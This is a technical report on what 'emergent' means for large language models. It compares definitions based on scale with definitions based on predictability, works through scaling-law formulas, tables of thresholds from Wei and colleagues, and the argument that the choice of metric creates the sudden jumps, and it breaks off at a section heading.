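# Emergent behaviour in large language models: definition by scale and definition by predictability from a model's parts

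## What "emergent" means when it is said of a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers often describe what such a model does as "emergent". The word comes from philosophy and the study of complex systems, where it describes properties that a whole has but its parts lack. For example, water is wet, but a single water molecule is not. In papers on language models the word has at least four meanings, and the same behaviour can be emergent in one sense but not in another.

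### Building and measuring a model

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities also depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are a long list of numbers. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor, GPT-3, has 175 billion.

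The parameters start out random. During pre-training, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in its explainer on emergence that people specify little of the result. Programmers choose the network's structure and the learning algorithm, but they don't enter facts such as "apples grow on trees", and they find out what the model can do only after training.

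Training compute is the number of elementary arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. "Scale" can mean compute, parameters or the amount of training text, and the three tend to grow together. Between Google's BERT in 2018 and its PaLM in 2022, parameters grew about 1,500-fold, and the training text grew from roughly 3.3 billion tokens to 780 billion. Rogers and Luccioni (2024) use these figures in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* to argue that comparing a small model with a large one often also means comparing a model trained on little text with one trained on a lot.

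The basic measure of how well pre-training has gone is the pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If that probability were always one quarter, the loss would be $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Many researchers quote the perplexity instead, which is $e^{L}$, here 4: the model does as well as a blind choice among four equally likely tokens. The two numbers carry the same information, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats them as one measure. Loss describes the raw model only. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but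 notes that it leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which developers teach a model to solve science problems or write code.

Loss falls smoothly as scale grows. Researchers call the formulas that describe this fall scaling laws, and the simplest are power laws such as $L \approx aC^{-b}$, where $C$ is the training compute and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to smaller models. If $b$ were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would multiply the loss by about 0.89. Such a law relates loss to scale, not to time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used OpenAI's figures to plot the loss of its models on a fixed set of its code against their release dates. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the earlier line by calendar year would have greatly overestimated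 later loss, but that error alone is not evidence against the scaling laws.

Most people care more about whether a model can add or translate than about its loss. To find out, they need a metric, a rule that turns the model's outputs into a score. For addition, one metric gives a point only when the whole answer is right, while another gives partial credit for each correct digit.

This report distinguishes abilities from behaviours. An ability is success at a task, as measured by a test score. A behaviour is a regularity in a model's outputs, whether or not it is useful. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) uses copying as its running example. A model that summarises a news article must be able to copy names that are new to it from the article. A good summarising score is an ability, and copying is one of the behaviours that contribute to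 it, but whether the model copied can't be inferred from the score alone. Other behaviours, such as repeating a phrase in a loop, don't help with any task. Much of the literature ignores the difference between abilities and behaviours. Rogers and Luccioni observe that authors use "emergent abilities" and "emergent properties" interchangeably, and that an "ability" in these papers is usually just a task with a particular test set.

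### Where the word comes from

The philosopher George Henry Lewes gave "emergence" its technical sense in 1875. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, philosophers have since used the word roughly for things that arise out of more fundamental things and yet are novel, or irreducible, with respect to them. The entry adds that each of those terms is slippery.

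Machine-learning researchers mostly got the idea of emergence from physics, through Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson was arguing against a view he found among particle physicists, that once science has the fundamental laws, the rest is application. He accepted that everything obeys those laws, but denied that one can "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe".

His first example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with one nitrogen atom above a triangle of three hydrogens. The nitrogen can tunnel through the triangle and turn the pyramid inside out, which it does about 30 billion times a second, so in the long run the molecule has no fixed top or bottom, as the symmetry of the underlying laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it inverts at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had seen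 it invert at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms, and the sugars that living things make all spiral the same way and never invert. The same laws govern all these molecules, but the sugars have a stable handedness that is not in the laws.

Deriving such things from the laws can be very hard. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone explained it. But Anderson remarks that people could work out the regularity of crystals in the mid-nineteenth century without any complicated reasoning.

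The essay claims that a change in size can bring a change in kind, and that knowledge of the parts may not be enough to work out the whole. These claims are logically separate (crystals fit the first and hardly fit the second), and each of the two main definitions of emergence in language models resembles one of them. Steinhardt's 2022 post *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* took up the first claim, defining emergence as qualitative change that comes from quantitative increases in scale. According to CSET, the best-known paper on emergent abilities drew on that post.

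The word "emergence" does not occur in Anderson's essay, so neither camp can cite it as the authority for its definition. In *Emergence*, a review covering fields from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) reports that Anderson first used the term in print in 1981, after his Nobel Prize had brought him invitations to speak to biologists. McKenzie defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its individual parts lack. Unpredictability often accompanies novelty, but he says no one has shown that it is either necessary or sufficient for novelty.

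### The uses in language-model papers

Two surveys have tried to sort the uses. Rogers and Luccioni count four. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, quote six definitions, starting with Lewes. The lists overlap only in part, but most of what is in them falls under one of these:

1. An ability is emergent if it appears with scale: small models lack it and large ones have it. Wei and colleagues gave this definition in 2022, and academic papers use it more than any other.
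2. A property is emergent if the model has it without explicit training for it.
3. A behaviour is emergent if it is hard to predict from the workings of the model's lower-level parts, as Holtzman and colleagues propose.
4. A capability is emergent if the model has become organised at a higher level, so that a few internal variables explain what it does without the detail of the weights. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue for this one.

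Rogers and Luccioni also found papers that use "emergent" for whatever a model learns from its pre-training data. This is nearly the opposite of the second use, and they suggest saying "learned" instead. They separately list a stricter version of the first use, in which the ability must appear suddenly and at a scale nobody predicted. Berti and colleagues add that people often loosely equate emergence with in-context learning, the ability to take on a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the parameters.

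Berti and colleagues think the definitions disagree less about what emergence is than about where to look for it. This is partly right, since applying the first definition means comparing scores across a series of models, while the third and fourth concern the inside of a single model. But the definitions also differ about what emergence is. If a model learned translation from bilingual web pages, translation is emergent for an author who means "acquired in pre-training" but not for one who means "acquired without any training for it". Both authors are looking in the same place, and more data about the model would not resolve their disagreement.

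### "Not explicitly trained for"

The second use is appealing because it seems to capture what surprised people about GPT-3. Its usual source is *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), the Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report formulates this use in two ways that are not equivalent.

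In the general sense, a system's behaviour is emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Bommasani and colleagues apply this to the whole history of the field. With machine learning, the way to perform a task emerges from examples, where a programmer would once have written it out. With deep learning, the features a network uses for prediction emerge too. Read literally, this definition covers everything that any trained system does, even a logistic regression. CSET accepts this and calls emergence the rule in deep learning. That is a reasonable way to distinguish trained systems from hand-written programs, but it doesn't help decide which behaviours of a language model are special. Soon after Bommasani and colleagues' report came out, Steinhardt argued in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) that the wording better fits a self-organising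 system, which tends to produce emergent behaviour. He preferred to keep the word "emergent" for qualitative changes that come from varying a quantity, as when ice melts.

The narrower formulation concerns in-context learning, which Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford call a property of GPT-3 that was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". This phrase combines a condition about training with one about what people expected, and a property could easily meet one without the other. Others picked up the idea. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) describes emergent behaviour as the surprising use of a model on tasks outside its explicit training.

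One condition for calling an ability emergent is that the model was not specifically trained for it. Pre-training has a single explicit aim, which is to predict the next token. If "specifically trained for" means "named in the training objective", every ability except next-token prediction again counts as emergent. The condition therefore has to be about the training text. Rogers and Luccioni see two ways to read it. On the strict reading, a property is emergent if the model had no exposure to training data for it. On the lenient reading, it is emergent even if the training text included such data, provided the developers did not know.

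Translation shows how much the two readings differ. Given a prompt with a line labelled as a French sentence and then a label for the English one, GPT-2 would attempt a translation, though translation was not part of its training objective. Holtzman and colleagues cite work which found that the presence of several languages in the training text helps explain why models can translate without task-specific training. On the strict reading, then, the ability was probably never emergent. On the lenient reading it was emergent until researchers checked the corpus, although the model's weights had not changed. The lenient definition therefore describes what developers know about their data. Rogers and Luccioni remark scathingly that, on this reading, training a language model is a very expensive way of discovering what is on the web. Their example is ChatGPT's chess, which at the time consisted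 of plausible-looking and often illegal moves, about what one would expect from a model whose training text probably included many game transcripts.

Arithmetic is harder to settle. Training corpora typically contain mathematical notation, so a model has been trained on examples of addition, but not necessarily on every sum. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. Suppose a model correctly adds a pair that occurs nowhere in its training text. It had "training data for that property" if the property is addition, but not if the property is adding that particular pair. The strict reading does not specify how narrowly to define the property, and both the broad and the narrow definition cause problems. If any worked sums in the corpus count as exposure, arithmetic is not emergent, and neither is almost anything else people write about online. If only the exact item counts, almost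 every new sentence a model writes is emergent.

A sensible middle course might be to measure how similar the training text has to be to a test question before it explains the model's answer. Rogers and Luccioni argue that nobody has such a measure. Researchers can search a corpus for little beyond exact matches, and a "new" test question may closely resemble something in the corpus. (Earlier work had found near-duplicates in the training data for about 30% of the items in three popular question-answering test sets.) Outsiders cannot search the training text of commercial models at all, because the companies do not disclose it. Rogers and Luccioni conclude that there is no evidence for any emergent property in the strict sense. This does not show that there are none, and they present the strict sense as an unproven hypothesis, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who uses the word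 that way.

Arithmetic also shows that the first and second uses do not always apply to the same ability. Steinhardt points out that arithmetic appeared in GPT-3 with only a 30-fold increase in model size. Where the smaller and larger models in a family are trained on the same text, the presence of sums in that text cannot by itself explain why only the larger ones can add. Rogers and Luccioni suggest that the larger models may have more capacity to learn from the same text. In that case, the ability appeared with scale even though the training data contained examples of it.

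One of the better candidates for emergence in the strict sense is a defect. Holtzman and colleagues mention that many large models, when asked for a translation, sometimes return an empty one, and they class this among behaviours that do not seem to come directly from the training data. Because it is not an ability, researchers who look for emergence in test scores would record it only as a wrong answer.

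### Predicted from what?

The other half of the Stanford phrase, "nor anticipated to arise", is more promising, and nearly every discussion of emergence includes something like it. But what people anticipate depends on the evidence they use, and writers in this debate often don't specify which of at least three kinds of evidence they mean.

Someone with a finished model might want to predict its behaviour from its weights. Holtzman and colleagues note that we can compute what any single artificial neuron will do for any input, because people built it to follow a known rule. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can also run the whole model and observe its output. But it is hard to use the weights to predict regularities in the output, such as a tendency to copy, before observing them.

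The prediction can also be made before the model exists, when a laboratory has only a training recipe (the architecture, text, objective and amount of compute) and wants to know how the resulting model will behave. Holtzman and colleagues describe cases where an intended behaviour failed to appear and where an unintended one did. Designers have built several architectures to make use of very long inputs, but tests suggest the resulting models often fail to do so. The Transformer's designers dropped an older step-by-step mechanism so that training would run efficiently on parallel hardware, and a strong tendency to copy was a side effect. Nearly all current language models use this architecture. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that no one anticipated GPT-3's in-context learning, by which they presumably meant that no one predicted it from the recipe, not that no one had worked it out from the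 trained model's weights.

The third possibility is to extrapolate from a series of smaller models to a larger one. This involves plotting a score against scale and extending the curve, which takes no knowledge of how the models work inside. Scaling laws do this well for loss. Scores on particular tasks change less smoothly, and CSET gives three-digit addition as an example of a task where the score seemed to jump.

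Success at one of these does not imply success at the others. Extrapolation from small models might predict a much larger model's addition score to within a percentage point without explaining how its weights carry out addition. Researchers have traced copying in trained Transformers to particular attention heads, the components that pass information from one position in the text to another. But they did so after others had noticed copying in the output, and the result does not show that anyone could have predicted it from the training recipe. Holtzman and colleagues make part of this distinction. Because few laboratories can afford to train a large model even once, they propose that researchers predict what an existing model will and won't do, rather than what a differently trained one would have done.

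In much of the argument over emergence, people answer one of these questions as if it were another. The definition by scale concerns whether a model's behaviour can be extrapolated from smaller models, so evidence that task scores follow smooth, predictable curves counts against claims of emergence in that sense. That evidence doesn't settle whether anyone can predict a model's behaviour from its weights.

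## Defining emergence by scale

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) survey other researchers' published results on GPT-3 and its contemporaries. They call an ability emergent when it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They conclude from this definition that nobody can foresee such abilities just by extending the trend in smaller models' scores: in their words, the abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating".

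The definition compares models that have the ability with models that don't, while the conclusion is about what someone who had only the smaller models could have known about the larger ones. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the definition, although the word "thus" implies that it does.

### From absence to unpredictability

To decide whether a model has an ability, Wei and colleagues compare its score with the score expected from random guessing, which is about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and almost zero on addition. They count an ability as emergent if models score close to random up to some scale and well above random beyond it. They call this change a phase transition, a term physicists use for events such as freezing.

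Scores can follow this pattern and still come from a smooth formula. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). Slightly relabelled, it is

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(\theta - d)\big), \qquad \theta = k\ln C + q,$$

where $\theta$ is the model's general capability, $d$ is the difficulty of the benchmark, $\alpha$ is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Capability grows with the logarithm of the training compute $C$, at a rate $k$, and $q$ stands for the quality of the training methods. Take $k = 0.168$, the average that Ho and colleagues found, and suppose that $\alpha = 10$. If a certain model scores 50%, a model with a tenth of its compute scores 2% and one with a hundredth scores 0.04%, while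 one with ten times its compute scores 98%. The ability is absent in the smaller models and present in the larger ones, so it is emergent by definition. But anyone who knew the constants could have calculated every score in advance.

Still, the "thus" is partly justified. A forecaster who has seen only scores of 0.04% and 2% can hardly estimate $\alpha$ and $d$, and Ho and colleagues remark that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve. The conclusion follows if the forecaster has only near-random scores and extends them in a straight line. Wei and colleagues may have meant "simply" to imply this condition. It is a strong assumption, since other measurements exist. On six tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answers kept improving in small models whose scores had not changed, although they could not use this to predict where the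 scores would rise.

Unpredictability also does not imply emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks on which models start near random and fall below it at around $10^{22}$ FLOPs. In one task, the model judges whether a bet was worth taking, after seeing examples in which every good bet happened to win and every bad one happened to lose. Extrapolating from the small models' flat scores would not have predicted the fall, yet no ability appeared.

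### The record of 2020 to 2022

Most of Wei and colleagues' evidence comes from few-shot prompting, a kind of in-context learning where the prompt contains a few worked examples. The table lists six cases from their survey. The last two columns give the next smaller model in the same family and the ratio between the two models' training compute, both worked out from the survey's list of models.

| Ability | Family | First model above random | Next smaller model | Ratio of compute |
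|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13B, $2.3\times10^{22}$ FLOPs | 6.7B, $1.2\times10^{22}$ | 1.9 |
| Three-digit addition and similar sums | LaMDA | 68B, $1.2\times10^{23}$ | 29B, $2.3\times10^{22}$ | 5.2 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175B, $3.1\times10^{23}$ | 13B, $2.3\times10^{22}$ | 14 |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 70B, $5.6\times10^{23}$ | 7.1B, $8.5\times10^{21}$ | 66 |
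| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280B, $5.5\times10^{23}$ | 7.1B, $1.3\times10^{22}$ | 43 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540B, $2.5\times10^{24}$ | 62B, $2.9\times10^{23}$ | 8.7 |

(B stands for billions of parameters. LaMDA, like PaLM, is Google's, and Gopher and Chinchilla are DeepMind's. MMLU is a set of exam-style questions on 57 subjects, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.)

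These thresholds are imprecise. Each is the compute of the smallest model that succeeded, and the ability could have appeared anywhere between that model and the next smaller one. The uncertainty in compute is a factor of two for three-digit addition in GPT-3 and a factor of 66 for MMLU in Chinchilla. A curve through as few points as Chinchilla's will look abrupt almost regardless of how performance changes between them.

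On the Word in Context task, GPT-3 did no better than chance with one-shot prompting, which gives the model a single worked example, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the problem was its design, which reads text in one direction only, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. Chinchilla also failed the task. PaLM, which also reads in one direction, failed at 62 billion parameters but succeeded at 540 billion. Greater scale was enough, so the developers' diagnosis was wrong, or at least the change they proposed was unnecessary.

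Wei and colleagues also call a way of prompting or further training a model emergent if it has no effect, or does harm, below a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only at 68 billion parameters. A related method, which trains a model to write the intermediate steps of a sum on a "scratchpad", helped with eight-digit addition from 40 million parameters. The first threshold is 1,700 times the second, so the "larger" models in the definition need not be large in absolute terms.

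They also sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests contributed by hundreds of researchers. They listed 67 tasks as emergent. Performance first rose above random with GPT-3 or LaMDA on 25 of these, and with PaLM on the other 42. Of the remaining tasks, performance improved smoothly on 58, no model beat chance on 45, and 40 fitted none of these groups. Because "near-random" is a matter of judgement, two authors had to agree on each emergent label.

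Arithmetic tasks appear in all four groups. "Simple arithmetic" improved smoothly, "modified arithmetic" was emergent, "multistep arithmetic" was flat, and a task called "arithmetic" was among the remaining tasks, with a note that it had emerged at one billion parameters. The definition therefore classifies particular tests, so whether arithmetic counts as emergent depends on the problems chosen.

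### A threshold that moves

The table suggests that the threshold of $2\times10^{22}$ FLOPs for three-digit addition depends on the model as well as the task. GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model could do the sums, but LaMDA's 29-billion-parameter model could not, even though it took almost exactly as much training compute and has more than twice as many parameters.

Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability first appears is "not an immutable property of the ability". Their best example is a set of 14 BIG-Bench tasks, including reading comprehension questions from the GRE (an American admissions test), understanding metaphors and finding the odd one out. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion were near random on all of them, while PaLM with 62 billion was above random. The gap between PaLM 62B and GPT-3 is smaller when measured in compute. PaLM 62B took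 about 8% less than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have done better because of better training data, with more code and more languages, and differences in design, such as splitting numbers into separate digits. Nobody had tested which of these mattered, because training a model of that size once for every difference would cost too much.

The model size needed for instruction following fell further. Researchers had tried to make models follow written instructions for unfamiliar tasks by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. This worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at 68 billion. Soon afterwards, another group got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter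 model whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models. The composition of the training data can also determine whether an ability appears. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which models of fixed size and compute learned a grammatical rule only when the data contained examples of it often enough.

Ho and colleagues estimated how fast thresholds fall in general, that is, how much less compute a model needs each year to reach the same capability. They first measured $k$, the return on extra compute, within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, where the training recipe was constant and only scale varied. They then attributed any progress beyond what extra compute would produce to better methods. Their central estimate is that the required compute falls about sixfold a year, with a range across the three families from no fall to fiftyfold.

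Word in Context shows how wide that range is. PaLM passed it in 2022 with $2.5\times10^{24}$ FLOPs. Three years of sixfold annual improvement would lower the threshold to about $1.2\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, less than GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model used. At the low end of the range the threshold would stay the same, and at the high end it would fall to $2\times10^{19}$. These figures are only illustrative, because the estimate is an average over many benchmarks and any single task may behave differently.

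Thresholds also may not all fall at the same rate. Ho and colleagues warn that improvements may increase training efficiency more at $10^{25}$ FLOPs than at $10^{21}$, but say they lack the data to check. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new architecture makes training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ FLOPs and four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. Two abilities with thresholds at those points would go from 100,000-fold apart to about 27,500-fold apart. If real improvements behave like this, dividing every entry in the old table by the same number would not correct it.

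Some recent small models appear to outperform larger ones. On Ho and colleagues' scale, which combines benchmarks including MMLU and a hard selection of BIG-Bench tasks, OpenAI's budget model GPT-4o-mini scores 1.66, just above the original GPT-4 at 1.60. Among 2025 models, o4-mini at its high setting scores 2.47 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, so the main evidence that the mini models are small is their names. o4-mini also reasons at length before answering, so some of its advantage comes from compute used after training, which Wei and colleagues' horizontal axis leaves out.

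Among frontier models, too, scale has become a poorer guide to ability. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than $10^{26}$ FLOPs to train, including some that set new performance records. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress. The same account reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning accounts for such gains.

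The disclosure is limited evidence about thresholds. The figure of $10^{26}$ FLOPs is 40 times the compute used to train PaLM 540B, so it does not show that any ability in the 2022 table appears at a lower scale. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the total includes reinforcement learning, and Vladimir Nesov adds in a reply that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. Kaplan's figures do, however, undermine the habit of inferring a model's abilities from its compute.

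The law also uses training compute as a measure of scale. Anthropic called $10^{26}$ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian bill on large AI developers. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of $10^{25}$. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that the higher threshold alone could miss some highly capable models.

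### Which models count as smaller?

PaLM 62B looks like a counterexample to the definition, because on those 14 tasks it has the ability and two larger models don't. An obvious reply is that "smaller" and "larger" apply only within a family of models built to one recipe, so the definition was never meant to compare PaLM with GPT-3. Differences between recipes can outweigh differences in scale. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares three families on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible continuation of a passage. Gopher, from 2021, matches Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with roughly a tenth of the compute.

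So the definition needs another term. An ability is emergent *in a recipe* $R$ if there is some scale $s^*$ such that models built to $R$ score near random below $s^*$ and well above random beyond it. Different recipes can have different values of $s^*$, or none. This disposes of the PaLM counterexample and makes the moving threshold unremarkable. The price is that "TruthfulQA is emergent" is no longer a complete statement: it was emergent in Gopher, while GPT-3 never beat chance at any size. (The test's makers had picked questions that GPT-3 got wrong.)

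Models in the same family aren't always trained on the same amount of data. In Wei and colleagues' list, every GPT-3 model was trained on 300 billion tokens and every PaLM model on 780 billion, but LaMDA's 29-billion-parameter model was trained on 132 billion and its 68-billion-parameter model on 292 billion. LaMDA's ability to add appeared between these two sizes. Rogers and Luccioni's complaint about such comparisons applies here.

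A harder difficulty is that the three measures of scale can disagree. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion. They took almost the same compute. Chinchilla is the smaller model by parameters, the larger by training text, and about equal by FLOPs. Equal compute does not make them equivalent, either. DeepMind's researchers fitted a formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, which van Duijn and colleagues give as

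$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

It works out at about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla.

Parameter count and training compute have since diverged much further. Developers now often train small models on far more text than would be efficient for training alone, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, from 2024, has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about $6ND$ operations, which comes to $7.2\times10^{23}$ FLOPs for LLaMA-3 8B and $3.2\times10^{23}$ for GPT-3. The newer model therefore has about a twentieth of the parameters but took more than twice the compute. If it passes a test that GPT-3 fails, the threshold appears to have fallen sharply in parameters, but in compute the larger model has succeeded where the smaller one failed, as the definition would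 suggest. Part of the apparent fall in thresholds among small modern models therefore comes from a change in how developers allocate compute.

Wei and colleagues mention Gopher and Chinchilla, and conclude that it may be wise to see emergence as a function of many correlated variables. This hardly affected their results in 2022, since most model families had raised parameters and compute together and the curves looked alike on either axis. But using several variables limits the definition, because one model is then clearly smaller than another only if it is no larger on any of them. Many pairs, such as LLaMA-3 8B and GPT-3, cannot be ranked. Wei and colleagues also raise the option of ranking models by their loss, but that replaces the definition with a different one.

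### Is the definition circular?

Some accounts of the field distinguish *large* language models from earlier language models by their emergent abilities. This is circular when combined with the definition by scale, which identifies emergent abilities as the ones that large models have. The statement "large language models have emergent abilities" would then be true regardless of the evidence.

This objection fails against Wei and colleagues. Their definition compares smaller models with larger ones, and they measure size in FLOPs and parameters, which anyone can count without testing what the model can do. The objection does apply to accounts that define "large" by ability. Oddly, those accounts would also count PaLM 62B as large on the 14 BIG-Bench tasks but not GPT-3, which has nearly three times as many parameters.

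Defining emergence by effective scale can be partly circular. PaLM 62B could be called effectively larger than GPT-3 because better methods got more performance from its compute. Researchers do speak of effective compute, and the idea is sensible for many purposes. But work like Ho and colleagues' estimates that gain from benchmark scores. If effective scale is inferred from ability, saying that an ability appears at a certain effective scale partly means that it appears in models that do well on tests. The definition is informative only if scale is measured independently of the abilities it is meant to explain.

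### Why the definition has lasted

Wei and colleagues expected later research to bring abilities to smaller models, and they stated that they did not aim to show that any ability requires a specific scale. Abilities have since appeared in smaller models, as they expected, so the change in thresholds doesn't contradict their claims. People often treat their table as a list of what models of a given size can and cannot do, and the change shows that this is a mistake.

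Wei and colleagues' definition is also easier to apply than any of its rivals. It requires only the sizes and scores of a series of models, so they could survey several companies' models from published results and label a whole benchmark by inspection. Deciding which scores count as near-random takes judgement, but two people agreed on 67 tasks, and others can check the lists.

The definition also has a practical use. Researchers often try an idea on a small model first because that takes less compute. The definition identifies cases where a smaller model's failure is poor evidence about a larger model built the same way, as with GPT-3 and Word in Context. It remains useful for this purpose even if someone later finds a recipe that works at a tenth of the scale.

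The definition is still standard. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) quoted it word for word as a starting point, and *LLM2IR* (2026), a paper on search and retrieval, repeated it without comment. Other authors have made it stronger. Van Duijn and colleagues' textbook says that emergent abilities "appear suddenly" once size or compute crosses a threshold, although it adds that the suddenness is disputed. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) says they appear "at specific scale thresholds rather than improving gradually". Wei and colleagues' curves encouraged this reading because they stay flat for a long stretch and then rise steeply. But their one-sentence definition does not mention speed, so an ability that rose slowly from chance over a thousandfold increase in compute would satisfy it.

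## Whether sudden jumps come from the models or from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that models improve smoothly and that the metric produces the jumps in Wei and colleagues' curves. Those jumps would otherwise suggest that something changes abruptly inside a model as it grows. Schaeffer and colleagues used a narrower definition of emergence than the definition by scale, counting only changes in a model's outputs that are sharp and unpredictable as scale increases.

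### How a smooth loss can give a sharp score

Suppose a task has one right answer, such as the digits of a sum, and the model's loss on each token of that answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a},$$

where $a$ and $c$ are positive constants. Because loss is a negative log-probability, the chance of producing the right token is

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)},$$

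which rises smoothly towards 1. Exact match is a metric that gives a point only when every token is right. If the answer has $m$ tokens and the model's errors are independent of each other, the exact-match score is about

$$p^m = e^{-m\,\ell(N)}.$$

A more lenient metric, token edit distance, counts the tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. This number is about $m(1-p)$. For a five-token answer, the two metrics compare as follows.

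| Chance of each right token | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

Between the first and second rows, the model's errors fall from 4 to 2.5, and exact match hardly changes. Between the second and third rows, errors fall to 0.5, and exact match rises by 56 points.

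Small tests make this worse. A model in the first row gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so on a test with a few hundred questions it will almost certainly score zero. Researchers also train few large models, which leaves gaps in the steep part of the curve.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false, but defend the formula as an approximation that gives curves of the right shape. If a model tended to get either the whole sum right or all of it wrong, exact match would be close to $p$ and there would be little distortion.

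They also describe the jump as appearing on longer answers, but in the formula, increasing $m$ has the same effect as increasing $c$. A longer answer therefore moves the whole curve towards larger models. It doesn't make the curve steeper on the usual logarithmic axis, because the steepness depends on $a$.

Berti and colleagues cite accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Fitting the formula to the first two gives a forecast of 70–80% for the third, depending on how the smallest model's size is rounded. Two points are too few for a real test, but the jump is roughly what the formula would produce. However, the fit needs $a$ to be 0.8 or 0.9, whereas the corresponding exponent in DeepMind's formula for the loss on ordinary text is 0.34. The loss on sums would therefore have to fall much faster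 with model size than the loss on ordinary text, and the general scaling law does not explain why it should.

Multiple-choice tests need a different version of the argument, because the answer is a single choice. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares abrupt scores in general to an athlete trying to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump gets steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply around the point where the athlete can jump a metre. Similarly, a model gets no credit for a multiple-choice question until it ranks the right option above the others. This explains a jump on one question, but for the score on a whole test to jump, the model has to start getting many questions right at about the same scale, which is a further assumption.

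### Three tests of the explanation

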